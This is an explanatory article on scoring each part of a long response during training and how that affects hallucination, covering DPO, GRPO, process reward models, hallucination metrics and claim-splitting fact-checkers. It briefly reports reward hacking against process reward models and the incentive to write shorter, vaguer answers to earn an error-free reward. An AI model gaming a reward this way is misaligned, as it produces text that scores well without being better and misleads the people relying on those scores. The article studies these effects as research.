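# Step-level reward scoring of long responses and its effect on hallucination

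## Background: hallucination, rewards and the parts of a response

Step-level reward scoring is a way of training language models that scores each part of a response separately, whereas the more common practice gives the whole response one score. Researchers developed it for mathematics and later applied it to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the input. A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, and scoring each sentence separately can distinguish them.

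### Three forms of hallucination

In the broad sense, a hallucination is content in a response that is false or that the given source or image does not support. Whether content counts as a hallucination depends on whether the response has to agree with the facts, a source or an image.

A model's response may have to agree with facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

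A response may have to agree with a document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary placed the election in 2016. They count the year as a hallucination because it isn't in the article, even though it is correct. Their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was wrong.

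A response may also have to agree with an image. For example, suppose a photograph shows a man reading a newspaper on a park bench, with a brown dog at his feet and a bicycle against a tree behind him. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text, describes it like this: "A man sits on a bench in a park. A brown dog lies at his feet. He is holding a blue umbrella. A bicycle leans against a tree behind him." The third sentence doesn't agree with the image, because there is no umbrella in it.

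Definitions of hallucination differ on whether it includes content that is unsupported but not known to be false. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and say a response hallucinates only if at least one claim is false. Maynez and colleagues count any claim that the source does not support. The choice of definition affects scores, because a judge (the human or machine that assigns them) using the stricter second definition will penalize a true statement such as "2016" if the source does not support it.

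### How a reward trains a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training with a reward shifts these numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective has two terms, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

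$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed copy of the model from before training. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how much the two models differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, the model can start producing kinds of text on which the reward is no longer accurate.

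Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is Rafailov and colleagues' method for pursuing this objective without a separate reward model. It needs only pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and it minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

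The preferred response is y<sub>w</sub>, the rejected one is y<sub>l</sub>, and 𝔼 is the average over all prompts and their pairs. The log-ratio h(y) compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference model. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred response's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected response's to −3. The difference is 5, multiplying it by β gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

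Each update therefore raises the probability of y<sub>w</sub> and lowers that of y<sub>l</sub>, with a larger effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The formula treats each response as a whole, so if the park description is rejected, the sentence about the dog is penalized along with the umbrella.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new responses during training and learns from their scores. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of G responses, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model scores them. The advantage of a response, meaning how strongly training should push it up or down, is its reward relative to the group:

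$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The index t stands for a token and appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token in response i gets the same advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all responses in a group succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of about +2.6, while each of four successes gets +1. If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *VeriGate* (2026) lists this weakness alongside the shared advantage. It could easily arise with long descriptions, because a strict judge that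 gives 0 to any description with an error would give 0 to the whole group if every description had one.

Implementations also differ in how they average. The original formula averages over the tokens of each response first and then over responses, so a token in a long response weighs less than one in a short response. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most current libraries instead average over all tokens in the group. This increases the weight of long responses, but all tokens in a response still get the same advantage.

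### Outcome and process reward models

Scoring each step instead of the whole response came out of work on mathematical reasoning. An outcome reward model is trained on whether the final result is right, while a process reward model is trained on labels for the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision, and it used grade-school problems. Annotators marked the first step in a solution that contained a major mistake. The steps before it were labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect", which yielded 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

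The outcome and process reward models gave similar results when the team used each to train the solver from the same fine-tuned starting point. Final answers were wrong in 12.7% of problems with the outcome model and 12.9% with the process model. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.4% and 3.8% respectively contained a faulty step, a difference well within the noise. Uesato and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that the outcome model's predictions agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They suspected that this might be peculiar to the dataset.

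Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, returned to the question with harder problems, a stronger model and 800,000 step labels. This time process supervision clearly did better. On recent school and competition exams, picking the top-scored of 100 sampled solutions gave a correct answer 72.9% of the time with the process model and 63.8% with the outcome model. The two models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the solver on them, so their result is about how well the reward models judge solutions.

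### A step in a proof and a step in a description

Both teams built their labels around the first mistake, which is sensible in mathematics because each step of a solution uses the ones before it, so one error can invalidate all the later steps. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, predict only where the first error falls because it can be unclear what "correct" means for a step after it. Lightman and colleagues scored a full solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a single step that is probably wrong gives the whole solution a low score.

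In a description, unlike a chain of this kind, a wrong sentence need not make the next one wrong, and a judge can check each sentence against the image. The third sentence describes an umbrella that isn't in the photograph, but the fourth correctly describes a bicycle. An annotator who followed the rule of Uesato and colleagues would mark the fourth sentence as incorrect because it comes after a mistake. A sentence can still inherit an earlier error, as the fourth would have if it had been "The umbrella shades his face".

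The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* rests on the same assumption. A process reward model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the four sentences about the park have normalised rewards of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. The tokens in those sentences then get advantages of 0, −0.5, −1 and +0.5 respectively. Training would make the true sentence about the dog less likely because the low-scoring sentence about an umbrella comes after it. This is much easier to defend in a proof, where an early step is partly responsible for where the argument ends up, than in a description.

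The test for a correct step also depends on the task. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that retrieve documents as they reason, observes that research on process reward models has mostly covered formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is right. A step that draws on retrieved text also needs a check against that text. Vision-language models need a similar check against the image. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) includes one in its reward for each sentence and credits process reward models for the idea.

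### Units of a response

When a response is not a proof, "step" can mean several things. The park description splits up as follows, if each word and full stop counts as one token.

| Unit | How the description divides | Scores | Where the error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | All four sentences together | 1 | Somewhere in the response |
| Sentence | At each full stop | 4 | "He is holding a blue umbrella." |
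| Claim | Into minimal statements: there is a man; he sits on a bench; the place is a park; there is a dog; the dog is brown; it lies at his feet; he is holding an umbrella; the umbrella is blue; there is a bicycle; it leans against a tree; it is behind him | 11 | "He is holding an umbrella", and arguably "the umbrella is blue" |
| Segment | Where the text turns from right to wrong and back | 3 | "a blue umbrella" |
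| Token | At each word and full stop | 34 | "umbrella", perhaps "blue" |

Sentences are the easiest to find automatically. To get claims, a person or model has to rewrite the text, and eleven is only one reasonable count. Liu and colleagues treat claim extraction as a design decision for whoever builds the evaluation. The blue umbrella is hard to label under their approach because they mark a claim about the population of a fictional country as unknown, not false, and the colour of an umbrella that does not exist looks like a similar case. Segments and tokens keep the original wording, which is convenient for training, but a single token often has no truth value of its own, as with "blue", which is wrong only because of what it describes.

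### Measuring hallucination in image descriptions: CHAIR and POPE

Much of the evidence on vision-language models comes from two measures, both about objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those known to be in the image. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

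Two invented captions for the park photograph illustrate how the scores are calculated. "A man sits on a bench beside his dog and a bicycle" mentions four objects, all present. "A man with an umbrella and a backpack rests on a bench with his dog" mentions five, but the umbrella and the backpack are not in the photograph. Two of the nine objects mentioned are hallucinated, so CHAIR-I is 22%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIR-S is 50%. Removing the backpack from the second caption lowers CHAIR-I to 1 out of 8, or 12.5%, but CHAIR-S stays at 50% because it depends only on whether each caption has any error.

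The metric covers 80 kinds of object from MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It ignores colours, positions and actions, so a caption that put the man asleep under the bench would score perfectly. It also does not penalise omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues used it to show that reward training can increase hallucination. When they trained one captioning system to score well on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but its CHAIR-S also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

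Another problem with CHAIR-S is that longer responses have more chances for an error. The S stood for "sentence" when captions were one sentence long, but current evaluations such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) request a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and still count it as one caption. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average caption length rose from 64 to 91, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A method that only shortens responses may therefore appear to fix hallucination.

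Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid this instability. POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the image ("adversarial"). Because half the objects are absent, a model that always answers "yes" is right on only half the questions. On the random questions, one early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered "yes" 96% of the time and was right on 53%.

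POPE takes its labels from MSCOCO, and some are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found that the ranking of models shifted noticeably. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a system that can sometimes answer after a single look at the image. Under the original labels, 234 of these quick answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, and another 41 were for questions that the re-annotation had dropped as ambiguous. Small differences in POPE scores are therefore weak evidence. POPE also doesn't test long responses, so a model could correctly answer that an image contains no umbrella and still include one in its description.

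### Detection and training

A judge can score responses well and still provide a poor training signal. Gadetsky and colleagues report that a process reward model trained on correct labels was prone to rapid reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds text that scores well without reasoning any better. Two questions about hallucination therefore need separate evidence: whether a judge that scores the parts of a response detects more hallucinated content than one that scores the whole, and whether a model trained on those part scores produces fewer hallucinations than one trained on a single score.

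## Why one score for a long answer misplaces the blame

The main argument for scoring the parts of a response separately is that it helps with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parts a reward should make more or less likely. If the whole response gets one score, the penalty for false sentences also applies to true ones. How serious this is depends partly on how much of a typical response is false.

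### How much of an answer is hallucinated

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted the hallucinated tokens in answers to financial questions. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and had to agree with numerical evidence supplied with the question. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. But the model answered each question eight times, and for 94.7% of questions at least one of the eight answers contained a hallucination. Questions for which most of the answers contained hallucinations accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

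These counts may be somewhat high. In a separate check of 90 samples, human annotators agreed with 81.3% of the hallucination verdicts from the paper's automatic evaluator, which caught 92.4% of the hallucinations the annotators found. If the same evaluator produced the pilot counts, it would overcount false claims by about 14%, too little to change the overall result much.

The choice of scoring unit matters more. "Umbrella" is one of the 34 tokens in the park description (2.9%), but the sentence containing it is one of four, so a sentence-level penalty still falls on some harmless words.

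### The same penalty on every token

Let A be the advantage that GRPO gives to every token in a response, H the set of hallucinated tokens and F the set of all the others. Before any clipping or averaging over length, the response contributes this to the update:

$$A\Big(\sum_{t\in H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{t\in F}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

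Each gradient is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely, given the text before it. If A is negative, the update moves against both sums. Moving against the first sum is the intended correction, but moving against the second makes faithful text less likely. F includes neutral words such as "the" here because they get the same penalty, although Li, Guo and colleagues exclude them.

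An answer of 300 tokens with 8 hallucinated ones has a hallucination rate of 2.67%, close to the pilot average. If half the answers in its group are error-free and get a reward of 1, and the other half get 0, this answer's advantage is −1. The penalties on its tokens add up to −300, of which −8 falls on the hallucinated tokens and −292, or 97.3%, on the rest. If the other seven answers in a group of eight were all error-free, the advantage would be about −2.65, which would put about −21 on the hallucinated tokens and −773 on the rest. The misplaced penalty on a single answer is therefore largest when the model rarely makes mistakes.

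An equal penalty still changes some tokens' scores more than others. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient on the chosen token's score is one minus its probability. That gradient is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.6 for one with a probability of 0.4. The scores of predictable words therefore hardly change, and the misplaced penalty probably mostly affects names, dates and figures that the model got right but could easily have written differently. The penalty also has little effect on a hallucination to which the model assigns a high probability.

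### Shorter and vaguer answers

The model is predicted to write less and make fewer definite claims, partly because the second sum above lowers the probability of correct details along with the wrong ones.

The other reason is the reward itself. Suppose that each claim in an answer independently has a 5% chance of being false. An answer with 20 claims then has a 36% chance of being free of errors, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. If only error-free answers are rewarded, the short ones will tend to score above their group's average, and training will reinforce them. Vague claims have the same advantage, since "revenue declined" is less likely to be false than "revenue declined by 11.4%". This would happen even if credit assignment were perfect, because writing less does raise the chance of earning such a reward.

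Li, Guo and colleagues found that answers lost content in their training runs when the whole answer received a single 0/1 reward. Only 39.1% of the financial answers made at least as many claims as the untrained model's, compared with 57.9% under their token-level method. Splitting the score doesn't by itself remove the incentive to make fewer claims, because a model that loses reward for each false token and gains nothing for true ones can still do well that way. A fixed reward for every true token encourages padding, as Li, Guo and colleagues also warn.

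### Evidence that penalties spill over

Direct evidence from mathematics shows that penalising a wrong answer can limit how much training raises the likelihood of correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight solutions per problem from models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each problem they started from the original model, made one GRPO update and measured how much more likely the correct solutions had become. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

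Many correct solutions became only slightly more likely after the normal update, and some became less likely. Without the penalties, the gains were substantially larger, and several times larger for many of the worst-affected problems. The team found that wrong solutions to the problems with the smallest gains were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. Their explanation is that similar texts have similar internal representations in the model, so penalizing one also makes the other less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools, and adds that wrong responses to which the model assigns low probability have an especially large effect.

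A long answer with one false detail is nearly right in this sense, so the effect could well be strong for hallucination, although neither paper tests that. Penalties are still useful, since training only on the correct solutions lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalty only on the tokens where it most held down the probability of correct solutions.

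### Correct answers with unfaithful reasoning

A single score can also reward false text. This is a particular risk with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, a correct answer raises the probability of every sentence in the chain, including the false ones.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, examined how often small reasoning models reach a correct answer through unfaithful reasoning, or the reverse. The models answered questions about news articles from the NewsQA dataset, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each sentence of the reasoning was faithful to the article. Some sentences have little to do with the answer, so the team also removed steps to find which ones mattered and counted those "key" steps separately.

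| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers | 67.40% | 92.00% |
| Chains with no unfaithful sentence | 6.00% | 28.35% |
| Chains with no unfaithful key step | 39.11% | 52.93% |
| New questions that led to unfaithful answers | 59.48% | 48.75% |

The 6% looks worse than it is, because one unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. If 95% of sentences were faithful, a chain of 50 would still pass only about 8% of the time. The figure for key steps is more informative, and is also well below the figure for answers.

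The last row comes from a test of whether the bad steps do harm. For cases with a correct answer and unfaithful reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the hallucinated statements. The smaller model gave unfaithful answers to 59.48% of them, compared with 32.6% of the original questions. This suggests that a misreading in the chain could affect the next answer even when the first was correct. The 59.48% rate is probably inflated, because the team generated five questions per case, tried each five times and kept the one with the most errors. A fairer baseline would be questions written from faithful steps and selected in the same way.

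Even with that reservation, the diagnosis is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of sound reasoning. Nie and colleagues also report that training on an outcome-only reward made hallucinations in the reasoning worse. Their method instead scores each sentence of the reasoning.

It is less clear that the reasoning needs a separate score for each step. A single score for the whole output, including the reasoning, would also stop rewarding bad chains. But if only clean chains were rewarded and 6% were clean, at least 61% of groups of eight independent samples would contain none, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. A graded score, such as the share of faithful sentences, would avoid this but would still give every sentence the same score.

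### The case that blame averages out

Training uses many responses, so a true sentence that appears in both good and bad ones is rewarded about as often as it is penalised. Suppose four descriptions of the park begin with the same true sentences about the man and the dog, and two of them then wrongly mention an umbrella. The two correct descriptions each have an advantage of +1, and the other two each have −1. The sentence about the dog gets a total of +1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, while the umbrella gets −2, so the net penalty falls on the error even though nobody marked it.

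For a given preceding text, the gradients of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. If the choice of token doesn't affect the final reward, the expected update is therefore also zero. Any blame that such a token receives in a single response is random noise, which more samples reduce.

Some of the blame that falls on true text is deserved, in a way. If mentioning the dog makes the model more likely to invent a leash, a whole-response reward will reduce invented leashes by making the sentence about the dog less likely, even though that sentence is true. A judge that only checks whether each sentence is true would miss this connection.

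Whether this defence works in practice depends on how much noise there is. In a small group of descriptions, the dog might by chance appear in one clean description and in both that mention an umbrella, for a total reward of −1. Li, Guo and colleagues measure noise as the variance of the gradient, and compare the whole-response reward with their own method, which gives each hallucinated token −1 and spreads the same total in positive reward over the faithful factual tokens. If the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, the whole-response reward for the 300-token answer has 300 times the variance of a single token. The token-level method has about 8.2 times that variance, if all 292 non-hallucinated tokens count as factual.

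Correlated gradients make the comparison much less certain. The paper proves that the variance of the token-level method is at most 4 times the square of the number of hallucinated tokens, and that the whole-response variance is at least the number of tokens in the answer. For a 300-token answer with 8 hallucinated tokens, the token-level variance is therefore at most 256, below the whole-response minimum of 300. With 9 hallucinated tokens, the bound rises to 324 and no longer guarantees lower variance. A 3,000-token answer with the same proportion of errors as the first example would have 80 hallucinated tokens and a bound of 25,600, so sparse errors alone don't guarantee less noise. The proof also leaves out clipping and length averaging, and it compares only the variation among responses with the same reward and pattern of errors. It gives a reason to expect less noise from the token-level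 method in fairly short answers with few errors, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

### Is outcome supervision harder in theory?

Labeling steps may be unnecessary if whole-response scores contain enough information to find the errors. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a result along these lines. It compares data with a reward for every step to data with only the total, and shows how to recover step rewards from the totals. The method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, summed over each response, best match the observed totals. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total.

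The learned rewards could in principle be too high for the dog and too low for the umbrella, and still give the right sum. That only works while the two always appear together, and sufficiently varied data will expose it. The theorem bounds the remaining error:

$$|\hat{J}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; n^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

J(π) is the average true reward of a model π, and Ĵ(π) is its average reward under the learned step rewards. Each response has n steps, and there are N scored responses and |𝓡| candidate reward functions. The allowed chance that the bound fails is δ. Coverage, C, is the largest ratio of how often π takes a given step in a given situation to how often the model that produced the data did. The sign ≲ omits a constant factor. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial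 factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large, since in this bound doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many scored responses for the same accuracy.

The result rests on assumptions that fit factual prose unevenly:

- **The total is the sum of the step rewards.** This is true if the total is a count of false sentences. It isn't true of a 0/1 reward for an error-free response, where a second error costs nothing, unless only the first false sentence is charged for. That would bring back the first-error labels used in mathematics.
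- **The true reward function is among the candidates.** A function that scores sentences about images has to recognise that "he is holding an umbrella" is true of one photograph and false of another. That is possible, but it makes for a demanding set of candidates.
- **The data cover what the trained model will write.** For language models this is the weakest point. The "situation" in which a model writes a sentence is normally all the text so far, so C becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for the usual token-by-token setting. If training doubles the probability of each of ten sentences, C is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. It would be 2 if earlier sentences could be ignored. Whether there is a bicycle in the photograph doesn't depend on the earlier sentences, but what the model writes next does.
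- **The responses were collected in advance by a fixed model.** DPO on a fixed dataset fits this description, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from a changing model.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study models that gather new data as they learn. Under a related coverage condition, they again find the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent. They also construct problems with only two steps in which the equivalence fails. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with the square of d, the number of dimensions in the reward function, when each step gets a reward, but exponentially in d when only the total is given. These problems were designed to be hard, and there is no reason to think that describing a photograph resembles them, but they rule out a general theorem that totals are always enough.

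Another way to get step scores from final scores is to complete the response many times from each point and see how the results change. Suppose half the descriptions that continue from the sentence about the dog are error-free, but none can be once the umbrella is mentioned. The umbrella sentence scores −0.5 because it lowers the chance of success by that amount, and the bicycle sentence after it scores 0 because it changes nothing. Jia and colleagues prove that such differences are a valid step reward if the estimates are accurate enough and cover the relevant situations. Using the chance of success itself can lead to the wrong behaviour, and here it would give the true bicycle sentence the same 0 as the umbrella sentence. But under a 0/1 reward, the differences would miss a second hallucination after the umbrella, which would also score 0.

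Both methods produce step scores, so they are arguments against collecting step labels, and much less against using step scores in training. Ordinary GRPO uses neither method, so the theorem doesn't justify it. Jia and colleagues themselves suggest that any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. Skipping step labels also saves less work for hallucination than for human-marked proofs, because an automatic judge that counts false claims has already checked them one by one. When Li, Guo and colleagues had their judge also mark the wrong words, checking took 3.0% longer.

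## Does judging each part find more hallucinated content than judging the whole?

A step score can only penalize the right step if the judge finds the error. Splitting a response into parts seems to help weak judges more than strong ones, and it can make a strong judge less accurate because the splitting introduces errors. Splitting also shows where an error is, but a judge can also locate errors by reading the whole response and marking the incorrect passages.

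### The split-and-verify procedure

Checkers that judge a response part by part usually work in five stages. They split the response, rewrite each part so that it makes sense on its own, find evidence, judge the part against the evidence, and combine the verdicts. An example from *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a family of small fact-checking models, shows how each stage can go wrong. A language model summarised an interview about airlines. Its summary says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, Trippler first says that both are within the airlines' control. He then adds "Weather, I understand" and criticises them only over labour, so the summary is wrong about the weather.

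1. Splitting: the sentence makes four claims, because it attributes a view on weather and a view on labour to both the airlines and the experts. Only the claim about experts and the weather is wrong. If the sentence stays in one piece, the judge may accept it because most of it is right. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem with claims that the system had not split far enough.
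2. Rewriting: on its own, "experts disagree" doesn't tell the judge what they disagree with. Someone has to add the missing context, and may change the meaning by doing so.
3. Finding evidence: if a search returns only Trippler's first remark, the false claim looks true. His concession about the weather comes in the next sentence.
4. Judging: even with the full passage, the judge has to infer that "Weather, I understand" is a concession.
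5. Combining: suppose the judge gives the three true claims a score of 0.9 and the false one 0.1. The average is 0.7, so the sentence passes, as it also would under a majority vote. The minimum is 0.1, so under that rule it fails.

Taking the minimum lets a single mistaken verdict on a true claim fail the whole response, and this becomes more likely as the number of claims grows. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, instead used the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more than they would an ordinary average, and accepted any response that scored above 0.5. The airline sentence would get 0.3 and fail. But one low score matters less as the response gets longer. If one claim scores 0.1 and all the others 0.9, any response with more than ten claims passes.

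*CREDENCE* (2026) argues for judging each claim separately because strong support for two claims can hide a third that the evidence contradicts. It rejects the whole if the evidence refutes any part. But elsewhere the paper describes the combined verdict as a majority vote, which would let two supported claims outvote a refuted one.

### Early evidence for smaller units

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) showed in *SummaC* that judging a summary sentence by sentence can reveal a hallucination that judging it as a whole misses. They checked summaries of news articles with natural language inference models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. Earlier attempts to do this had done little better than guessing. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article supported a three-sentence summary, although the third sentence was hallucinated. When the model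 instead compared each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the article, the best matches for the first two sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the best match for the hallucinated sentence scored 0.04.

The team then varied the unit for both the article and the summary, using six datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The two models differ in their training data, and all results in the table use the simple method of averaging the best matches.

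| Article divided into | Summary divided into | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | Not divided | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Not divided | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Not divided | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Not divided | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both the article and the summary improved the weaker model's score by up to 14.8 points, but splitting the summary alone improved it by only 1 point. These models were trained on pairs of sentences, and Laban and colleagues found in pilot experiments that the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the model shorter pieces of the article to check against.

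The stronger model scored 72.1% both when the two texts were kept whole and when both were split into sentences. Laban and colleagues still recommended splitting into sentences, partly because it allowed a better way of combining the scores. A small trained component that used all the matches for each sentence, instead of only the best one, raised the stronger model's score to 74.4%. The summaries were short, usually three sentences or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about judging a long response as a whole.

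FActScore, published in 2023, splits biographies written by language models into "atomic facts" and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. The resulting score can distinguish a biography with one false fact from one with ten, whereas a single verdict of "contains an error" would be the same for both. But this finer score doesn't show that the judge overlooks fewer errors.

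M-HalDetect, a dataset also from 2023, applies the idea to image descriptions by labelling their segments. In the park description, "a blue umbrella" would be one segment. Researchers now use the dataset to test newer detectors.

### When splitting stops helping

*MiniCheck* tested whether dividing sentences further improves detection. Its benchmark combines ten datasets in which people labelled whether documents support a sentence. The team split each sentence into atomic facts, typically two to four, and rejected the sentence if any fact failed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 75.6%. Of seven smaller checkers, four improved by 0.1 to 1.2 points and three got worse by 1.4 to 3.3 points. Running GPT-4 on the benchmark cost $212 with splitting and $107 without it.

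This comparison starts from sentences, so it suggests only that a judge that already has a sentence and the right documents gains little from splitting the sentence into smaller pieces. It isn't evidence for judging whole responses. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding the documents.

Hu and colleagues also tested complete responses. They split the text in three ways and searched for evidence separately for each part. The next table gives some of their balanced accuracies. WiCE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains ChatGPT responses averaging 67 tokens. AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialised checkers (this version of MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters), while GPT-4o-mini is a general language model.

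| Splitting method | WiCE, AlignScore | WiCE, MiniCheck | FELM, MiniCheck | FELM, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 80.0% | 56.8% | 65.3% |
| VeriScore | 52.2% | 74.7% | 59.0% | 67.3% |
| Wice | 56.3% | 76.8% | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| FActScore | 56.9% | 71.1% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

On single claims, splitting raised the weaker AlignScore's results by about 2 points at best and lowered MiniCheck's by between 3 and 9. On complete responses, the splitting method mattered more. GPT-4o-mini gained 2 points with VeriScore, which extracts only checkable claims and produced about five per response. It lost more than 7 points with FActScore's method, which produced nearly nine.

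Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and harm strong ones. They cite a similar result from the FELM paper, where splitting responses into claims helped ChatGPT as a judge but made GPT-4 worse. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the stronger judge got the highest FELM score in the table with split responses. Still, the method that produced the most parts did worst in three of the four columns.

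To find out why, the team looked at cases in which the checker judged the whole text correctly but made a mistake after it was split. Some parts had lost important context or become ambiguous, some repeated each other, and some had changed meaning. One response about the Su-57 fighter jet ended by listing what its success would depend on. FActScore's method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits both the aircraft and what the factor affects. VeriScore's method left the sentence out.

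Many of these errors are fixable. When a language model reviewed and revised the splits, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's method, and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Both revised scores are above the 65.3% it reached without splitting. Most of the loss with FActScore's method therefore came from bad splits, and judging well-split parts separately may give a small advantage.

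Newer systems may also split more reliably. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. The reviewers found problems in 11, most of them minor, including five slight changes of meaning. They found no claims that the splitter had invented or omitted. Correcting the 11 splits changed the combined score by an average of 0.07 in the affected cases and 0.006 across all 120.

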